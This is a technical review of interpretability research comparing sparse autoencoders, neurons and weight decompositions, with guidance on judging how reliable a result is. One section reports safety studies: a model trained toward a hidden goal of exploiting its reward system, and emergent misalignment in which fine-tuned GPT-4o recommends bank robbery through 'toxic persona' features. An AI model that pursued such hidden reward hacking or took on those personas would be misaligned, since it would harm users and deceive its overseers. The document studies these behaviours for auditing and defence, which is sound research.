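In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this benchmark underestimated SAEs. They labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". After applying a filter that favoured latents with strong effects on the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the SAE scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

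Removing the filter for strong effects made only a modest difference, so good labels seem to account for much of the improvement. But the test covers only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched latent, and the SAE may not have one for the concept someone needs to control. The comparison with LoRA also uses AxBench's original concepts for LoRA but new, often simpler ones for the SAE. Prompting did better on the new concepts too.

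### Choosing the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering on a simpler kind of concept, the language a model answers in. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and its score combines how often the answer is in the target language with how relevant the answer is. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 and steering with selected neurons scored 80.1. Two ways of prompting for the target language scored about 67. The SAE version of difference in means scored 42.3, and it scored lower than the plain version in every language.

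Some algebra shows what this comparison measures. Let $\bar h_t$ and $\bar h_s$ be the average activations for the target and source languages, $\bar z_t$ and $\bar z_s$ the average codes, and $\bar e_t$ and $\bar e_s$ the average reconstruction errors. The plain method steers along $\bar h_t - \bar h_s$. The SAE version steers along

$$D(\bar z_t - \bar z_s) = (\bar h_t - \bar h_s) - (\bar e_t - \bar e_s).$$

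A perfect SAE would therefore give the plain direction. At the same layer and step length, the SAE version could do better only if removing the average errors happened to help. The method uses every latent whose average differs between the languages, so it doesn't test whether a few well-chosen latents would give better control.

The results by language suggest that the errors matter. The SAE version scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, where the plain direction scored 84.6. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the SAE's training data may not have covered all the languages well.

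The methods also used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the plain direction worked best at layer 20 and the SAE at layer 25, and they conclude that they can't identify the SAE as the cause of the gap from this experiment. SAEs were available for only five layers, but these included layer 20, where the plain direction worked best.

### Finding a bias, a hidden goal and a persona

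In the best-known successes, the researcher starts without knowing what to look for. In 2024, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They traced which latents influenced the classifier, and a person picked out the ones related to gender. After they removed those latents, the classifier did much better on biographies where gender no longer predicted profession, which is a direct test of the intended skill. Kantamneni and colleagues count this among the few cases where SAEs have helped with a real task, but note that each such study examines one example and that the baselines vary in rigour.

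In a 2025 auditing exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. Three found it, using SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, and failed. The exercise shows that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but not that the successful teams needed them.

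The most detailed case concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

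To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and searched it in stages:

1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and ranked latents by how much their average activity rose.
2. They took about 1,000 latents with large increases and steered the original model with each one.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
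4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly to work out what each one represented.

One of the ten was a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models. Wang and colleagues had selected latents for their effect on the original model, so the first result partly follows from the selection. The second is stronger evidence because it involves different models and the opposite edit.

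Other evidence doesn't depend on the SAE. OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before answering. After training that rewarded bad advice, it sometimes described itself in that reasoning as having a "bad boy persona" or some other character, more often than models rewarded for good advice did.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later supported the general finding by comparing SAE latents in four open models before and after training that made them misaligned. The training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to nearly normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents, they repeatedly found stories about villains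 and domination.

Other methods can reach this result without SAEs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. It also identified a persona subspace before training any misaligned model and compared its effects with those of random ones, which makes it more likely that the personas were in the model before that training. A researcher who already has a misaligned model could probably find a useful steering direction without an SAE. The SAE mainly contributed a set of separate candidates that people could read and name.

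### Are SAEs for discovering concepts rather than acting on them?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a rule that would explain most of these results. SAEs tend to do worse than simpler methods at detecting or controlling a concept chosen in advance, but they are powerful for finding out which concept matters. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher who understands surprise may not know beforehand that it predicts which headlines people click.

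The clearest evidence that sparse features can beat simpler methods comes from Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines. They selected latents whose activity predicted clicks and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models and prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

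Peng and colleagues explain why an imperfect latent can be good enough here. Suppose the protest latent misses 30% of headlines about protests. A detector based on it would miss them too. But a researcher who only wants a hypothesis can have all the headlines labeled for whether they mention protests, then test the hypothesis on those labels. The latent is used only to suggest the concept, so its mistakes don't affect the final test.

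They attribute the defeats to the information that a reconstruction loses from the original activation. This loss is real, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector using SAE latents will do worse than a linear probe. The SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so a weighted sum of latents can separate some classes that no weighted sum of the original activation's entries can. In the experiments, this possible advantage seldom outweighed the lost information.

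| Case | Concept named in advance? | Result compared with simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Yes | Lost to a linear probe |
| 113 classification tasks | Yes | No average gain |
| AxBench steering | Yes | Lost to prompting and difference in means, but beat linear probes |
| Output language | Yes | Lost to a plain direction, neurons and prompting |
| Stopping a model from writing regular expressions | Yes | Won when labelled data were scarce |
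| Hypotheses about headlines | No | Won |
| Faults in datasets | No | Made faults easier to spot, but probes could find them too |
| Hidden objective | No | One of several methods used by the successful teams |
| Biased classifier | No | Removed the bias after a person had identified the latents |
| Misaligned personas | No | Found readable causes; other methods found related directions |

The clearest exception is a task involving regular expressions, a notation for text patterns in computer code. The concept was known in advance, yet Karvonen and colleagues found that removing SAE latents worked better than the baselines. Smith and colleagues consider the task somewhat niche, since an SAE can easily capture such a simple concept. Another exception is an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, where detectors using SAE latents had a slight advantage. These detectors combined information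 from the whole prompt, and Smith and colleagues suspect that a baseline that did the same would also do well.

The biased classifier and the persona latents are hard to classify as either discovering concepts or acting on known ones, because the researchers first discovered a concept and then acted on it through the same latents. The position paper's original title said to use SAEs "not to act on known concepts". The version published in 2026 dropped those words and says that SAEs may also be useful for known concepts.

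The table shows a weakness in the rule. Detection and steering have large benchmarks with strong competing methods, while discovery studies usually test only whether the SAE found something true. When discovery studies also tried other methods, those methods often succeeded too. Subhash and Josh found a latent that picked out ungrammatical sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical in a well-known dataset, but they also showed that an ordinary probe could reveal the same errors. The headline study is the main case in which SAEs beat other methods in a direct comparison on discovery.

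### The defenders' reply

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the loss of interest in SAEs an overcorrection, while admitting that they had not helped with the author's own research. agarriga argues that SAEs are still the best attempt at decomposing a model's concepts and that better designs may fix their faults. However, Subhash and Josh found no statistically significant improvement in probing from newer SAEs, even though these reconstruct activations better.

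Defenders of SAEs have a stronger case when they object to particular comparisons. Results depend on the layer, the SAE, how researchers choose latents, and even the wording of the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a sentiment experiment on Gemma-2-2B in which the gain from SAE-based circuits was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another. They also describe a system that corrects wrong answers by adjusting latents towards the correct token. Someone has to supply that token, so the system's success rate can't be compared with that of a method that isn't given the answer. Such differences could hide real advantages of SAEs, but they can also make SAEs look better than they are, as the comparison with last-token baselines did.

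The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. Nobody investigating GPT-4o's bad car advice had an obvious reason to train a probe for toxic personas. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but one dictionary can serve many such investigations. When the target is already known, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying a well-tuned probe for detection and plain directions for control before turning to an SAE.

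A fairer test of discovery would give two groups the same unfamiliar problem and the same limited time, but only one group an SAE. Subhash and Josh think the group with the SAE might do better. In their own work, the SAE tools made faults in datasets much easier to find, and their probe-based alternative might have missed a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important.

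## Would neurons or weights be better units than learned features?

Every method described so far studies the model through a second trained network, which introduces its own problems, such as reconstruction error, absorption and shortcuts in circuits. Researchers accepted these problems because they believed the model's own neurons were too muddled to study. In late 2026 several groups challenged that belief. If most neurons have a function that a person can describe, a learned dictionary may misrepresent the model for no benefit.

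### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars has long been the standard example of polysemanticity. An introductory article by AISafety.info gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars share no relevant feature and the neuron responds to both by chance.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this and similar evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the older view. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in pictures that contain neither.

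Another example dates from 2019, when Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the model was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

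InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. In a small network, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, one would instead expect neurons in a small network to mix unrelated things.

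*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, another early image network, whose neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components did. But Cammarata agrees that early designs produce messy late layers, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### One job with offshoots

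For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neuron activations in such models can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. The audit found that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower; in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

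The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter pair. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, although each stage is obviously related to the one before.

A chain of plausible links can connect almost anything, so the 90% depends on how generous the judge is. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activity and with what counts as one thing. The weak activations of a "Titanic" neuron, for example, include other voyages and steam engines. To test the estimate, raters could judge whether pairs of texts are related without knowing which pairs came from the same neuron and which from two different ones. If they found links nearly as often in the pairs from different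 neurons, the estimate would mean little.

*Media Monitor* gives three critical reactions from the MIT Technology Review report. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

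Potts's criticism was fair in October, when the essay was, in its own words, a working hypothesis and its language-model figures were preliminary. Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic have since published measurements. These don't resolve Hilton's objection, because someone could correctly label every neuron and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata grants that the new results are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

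### Why a neuron's output changes the picture

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the texts that activate it. One can also look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In many current models, a neuron has two input directions, $g$ and $u$, and one output direction, $w$. For an input $x$, its activity and its output are

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w.$$

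SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The factor with $g$ therefore works as a gate. If $g \cdot x = 3$ and $u \cdot x = -2$, the activity is $-5.7$ and the neuron adds $-5.7w$. If $g \cdot x = -3$ instead, the activity is only $0.28$. The neuron can only add a multiple of $w$, positive or negative.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the output "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description based on when it activates doesn't mention the name.

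Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure is directly relevant to superposition. Suppose concept A has the direction $(1, 0)$ and concept B has $(0, 1)$, and two neurons write $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their sum is $(2, 0)$, which is pure A, although each neuron also adds or subtracts B. If models relied heavily on such cancellation, researchers who read one neuron at a time would find mixtures of concepts throughout the model.

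To read the outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a direction in a middle layer into words. It averages, over many token positions, how small changes at that layer affect later activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt this average, and they built a corrected version. Concepts the lens can't translate into words might also go uncounted.

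A neuron's fixed output direction $w$ doesn't guarantee a fixed effect either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. He optimised these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary neurons may be nothing like them. Still, a list of words for $w$ is only a hypothesis about what the neuron does, and it has to be tested at the strengths and in the combinations that occur naturally.

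### How many neurons does a model need at once?

In November Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits the MLP in each layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and routes each token to a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

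This is one model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The share falls as models grow, but the number rises:

| Family of ordinary (dense) models | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
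| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Goodfire model's figure leaves out a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8% to 18%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router also complicates the figure, because it sorts the tokens before they reach the other experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting, since a simple clustering of the same tokens made neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run that check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity.

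A description of the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. An SAE typically uses dozens or hundreds of latents. The description in neurons is much longer, but neurons are the model's own parts, and the SAE's shorter description leaves out the reconstruction error.

Far fewer neurons are enough for a narrow question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their influence on the difference between the two forms' scores, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the difference, and replacing only those 200 with their averages removed almost all of it. SAE circuits needed a similar number of latents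 to do as well.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. First, researchers had treated the entries of the MLP's output as neurons, but these have no privileged basis. Using the real neurons, one step earlier, made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers had used a weaker method to estimate each neuron's influence, and a better one closed the remaining gap. The circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra node, so missing information doesn't explain why SAEs lost their advantage.

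The figures of 200 and 286,000 are compatible. The verb test needs only the neurons that distinguish singular from plural, while the others, held at their average values, keep the rest of the model working, but preserving every prediction on ordinary text takes many more neurons.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment described earlier, using the chat version of the same Llama model. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found 257 influential neurons, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that match the ones Anthropic found in Claude with transcoders. Changing the activity of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital"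 neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

The researchers chose those 23 neurons partly for their clear descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show that the other 234 are equally clear. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that someone has to find principled ways to group them. People wanted learned dictionaries largely to group scattered activity into concepts in this way.

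### Do neuron labels pass the tests that SAE labels failed?

Neurons have a real advantage over latents because they are certainly part of the model, while a latent may not be. But every direction in activation space is also part of the model, so this doesn't make a neuron the right unit. If ten neurons jointly represent France, and each also helps represent other countries, none of them is the model's France feature, even if the label "France" fits it well.

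In the main result from Tigges and colleagues, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages where the neuron fired from random text. Random text is easy to tell apart from those passages, so a description that is much too broad could still pass. The same objection is familiar from work on SAEs.

Tigges and colleagues also ran stricter tests. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. They then ablated the neuron and measured how much of the damage to its own model's predictions the simulated activity could repair. It repaired 73% of what was recoverable. Unlike an ordinary label score, this score depends on those predictions, so a neuron that detects something its model never uses would have no damage to repair. In another test,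 agents used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description includes a strong trigger, though it could still miss others.

Tigges and colleagues also examined whether a neuron has one role or several. They grouped the occasions when a neuron fires by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and called each group a mode. Most neurons have one mode, or one whose effects greatly outweigh those of the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare "tornado" mode. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

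A score means little without knowing how random units score, as the experiments on SAEs with random parts showed. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines in their analysis of roles. Neurons in an untrained model would be another useful baseline, because single-token detectors there could also have accurate labels. These neurons should not do well on the simulation test, since ablating a neuron can't do much harm to a model that has learned nothing.

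All these results also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, such as jailbreaks, gibberish, and prompts with new patterns that the model must learn in context. Detectors built from SAE latents did worse on new jailbreaks than on familiar ones, and neuron labels may well have the same weakness.

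Neurons have performed fairly well on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword or similarity searches. The neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Steering with neurons also worked well in the previous section's test of output languages.

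### Superposition in one place but not another

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all parts of the model alike. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features anywhere.

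Linsefors argues in part that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. In GPT-2 small, 12 layers of 3,072 neurons all write to it, so 36,864 output directions share 768 dimensions. She also argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that the model would probably lose more by correcting the errors than it gained from the superposition. If she is right, researchers could study MLP computations through neurons and use sparse dictionaries only for the residual stream that connects the layers.

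In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take the opposite view of neurons, which they say contribute to several features in ways that depend on context. They also describe a problem that remains whichever view is right. Units in different layers are connected through the crowded residual stream, so the weights can link two units strongly by accident. They call these links interference weights. Someone who reads a circuit directly from the weights may see a connection between two well-labelled units that never matters on real text, because the units are never active together.

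Curved representations are difficult for neurons too. Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure inside networks "abundant and undeniable". Each neuron writes along one line, so representing the weekdays as a circle takes several neurons, just as it takes several latents with one direction each.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights. It writes a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices,

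$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

each of which reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. Training looks for pieces, called subcomponents, that add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Researchers test this by switching off the subcomponents that an input supposedly doesn't need and checking that the output stays the same.

The same matrix can split in many ways, and the inputs determine which split is best. For example,

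$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the model only receives multiples of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the first split needs one piece per input and the second needs two. If it receives multiples of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the reverse is true. An SAE is meant to find directions in the activations, whether or not the next matrix acts on them differently. Parameter decomposition is meant to find separate operations, and it can be applied to attention as well as MLPs, whereas neurons don't help with attention weights.

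Neurons are one possible answer to this problem, because an MLP's matrices can always be split into one piece per neuron. If the model packed more operations into an MLP than it has neurons, a good decomposition should need more pieces than that. But Linsefors cites a result from VPD, Goodfire's method of this type, which found fewer live subcomponents in the MLPs than neurons. This supports her view but doesn't prove it, because a method that rewards using few pieces could merge operations that always occur together in its data or miss rare ones, as narrow SAEs do with features.

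### Descriptions with no units at all

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, mentioned earlier in connection with planned rhymes, doesn't use a fixed list of units. It describes an activation in English instead of a sparse code, then reconstructs the activation from that description. A description can express relations between concepts, which a list of active latents can't, and nobody has to choose a dictionary size or label anything afterwards. However, a fluent description can contain false details and still be good enough for the reconstruction. The method also describes a state rather than a computation, so it provides no parts to connect in a circuit.

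### What would decide between them?

The comparison by Arora and colleagues is a good start because it tested neurons and SAEs on the same model and task, with the same measure of success. But choosing verb forms is an easy task, and the test didn't include transcoders, the usual units for circuits. A broader test would compare neurons, transcoder latents and weight subcomponents on the same prompts, with the same limit on explanation length. Researchers would then use each explanation to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to, on both ordinary and unfamiliar kinds of text.

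The case for neurons would be stronger if a few labelled groups of them predicted these results about as well as latents did. It would be weaker if a handful of latents could explain what otherwise took thousands of small contributions from neurons, and if those latents passed the tests for false shortcuts. The two kinds of unit may also overlap considerably, as suggested by the neuron-like latents in the Gemma 3 transcoders mentioned earlier.

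Researchers can also check one method against another. They could use a transcoder to propose a circuit, find the neurons that carry out each step, and ablate those neurons in the original model. If the circuit skips a step, the neurons for that step should still affect the answer. Researchers could also use a dictionary to suggest which of several hundred influential neurons belong together, which Arora and colleagues still had to do by hand.

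## How should a reader judge whether an interpretability result is reliable?

A reader can start by comparing what the paper claims with what the researchers measured, because the two often differ. For example, researchers may report that a model computes a concept when their probe shows only that the model's activations contain information about it.

The verb often indicates which of the four claims a paper makes. "Recovers" is about the model's true features, "responds to" is about meaning, "uses" or "relies on" is about the model's computation, and "improves" or "controls" is about usefulness. "Represents" and "encodes" are ambiguous, so the reader has to look at the experiment.

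### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each kind of claim. They divide usefulness into prediction and control, which need different tests.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent has this meaning | The label fits a few chosen texts that activate the latent | The label predicts which new texts activate it and which don't | The label also holds up against near misses and deliberate counterexamples, and doesn't fit similar latents |
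| It predicts an outcome | The two correlate in the data used to find the latent | It predicts well on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | It works on other kinds of data, the baseline had the same labels, and the researchers ruled out leaks and misleading cues |
| The model computes with it | Behaviour changes after an edit without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changing only the relevant meaning of the input changes the latent, and tests rule out reconstruction error and other routes |
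| It can control the model | A few chosen examples look good | It beats a baseline, and the researchers measured side effects | The baseline had equal tuning, and the control is robust and lasts |

Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so a paper can have strong evidence for a feature's label but weak evidence for a mechanism. A successful edit is only moderate evidence for a mechanism because it can work through a route the model doesn't normally use, as in the patching illusion.

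The table has no row for recovering a language model's true features. Nobody has a list of these features, so a paper that reports recovering them needs unusually strong evidence.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

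Testing many latents in a dictionary can produce false positives by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 24,576 latents that are unrelated to an outcome, and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. About 1,230 latents will pass. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0002%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this correction solves only the easy cases, since methods can also find strong patterns in networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure a wrong answer. The average error of an explanation $e$ is then

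$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(M(q),\, e(q))\big],$$

where $M(q)$ is the model's real answer to question $q$, $e(q)$ is the answer the explanation gives, and $D$ measures the difference. A question might be "What does the model output if we set this latent to zero?"

An estimate of this kind can go wrong in four ways:

- It may be noisy, so that another sample of texts or another seed gives a different explanation.
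- Every allowed explanation may fit badly, as when researchers allow only single directions and the feature is a circle.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The error may measure something other than what the paper claims, as with the probe above.

More data reduces noise, but it can't decide between explanations that answer every question equally well. For that, researchers have to ask different questions.

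To find out whether a score is better than chance, researchers can run the whole analysis again on $B$ altered models that lack the supposed mechanism. If $b$ of these score at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 altered models and none scoring as well, this gives $1/21$, or just under 5%, so the test can be fairly cheap.

*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to three probing results, with 100 randomised models for each. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised versions only in the middle layers, because much of this information is already in the token embeddings and is preserved by random layers. The third set of probes predicted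 a place's location from its name in Pythia-160M. The randomised models kept the trained embeddings, so any advantage of the trained model had to come from the layers after them. The trained model was clearly better by the final layers, so this result passed the test.

How the model is altered therefore determines what the test can rule out. A comparison with fully random weights shows whether training made a difference. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights shows whether the later layers added anything. The frozen SAEs described earlier serve the same purpose for dictionaries. None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the information.

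*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, from these checks. A researcher can browse latents for ideas but should test an idea before reporting it as a finding.

### Faithfulness and uniqueness in SAEs

An SAE result raises two separate worries. The first is about faithfulness, or how much of the activation the SAE preserves. More sparsity tends to reduce faithfulness, even as the latents become easier to read. Researchers can check faithfulness with the loss score described earlier, but they should compute it on the task they are explaining, since a good average over ordinary text can hide a large loss on one concept.

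The other worry is that different dictionaries can fit the activations equally well, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose an SAE represents praise with one latent at strength 2. Two latents with the same direction, each at strength 1, would give the same reconstruction and L1 penalty, so the loss can't determine how many praise latents there should be. The problem is more serious when the dictionaries have quite different directions.

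To fully establish that a result is reliable, researchers would have to show that the data and the dictionary meet the conditions for a unique solution, which nobody has done for a language model. A more practical test is to repeat the analysis with dictionaries of other sizes, seeds and designs, and see whether the conclusion stays the same even if the individual latents differ. If every dictionary supports the conclusion that the model identifies Texas before Austin, that conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of latents, although all the dictionaries could still share an error such as absorption.

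### Why "the circuit" may be only "a circuit"

Several different circuits can also pass the same test, as a small example from *The Dead Salmons* shows. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Researchers commonly test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. A circuit containing only $A$ passes this test perfectly, as do a circuit containing only $B$ and one containing both. Choosing the smallest circuit makes this worse, because it rules out the circuit with both neurons, which is the complete one, and still leaves a tie between the other two.

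Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0, which rules it out. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both neurons. In a large network, researchers usually don't know which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative explanations for a network small enough to check almost exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, which assign a logical operation such as AND or OR to every neuron. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the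 median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the number, so networks with less spare capacity may be less ambiguous.

Many alternatives also exist in a real language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 predicts that John gave the drink to Mary. They searched for circuits repeatedly, penalising overlap with those already found. Two of the resulting circuits always ranked the correct name above the other one when every connection outside the circuit was set to zero. These two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96.

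A set of 20 circuits shared only 11 connections, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a single mechanism. But those 11 connections alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, so they look like a common core. When the researchers banned the three most important of them, their search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good ones when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks. Whether a connection seems essential can therefore depend on how broadly researchers define the task.

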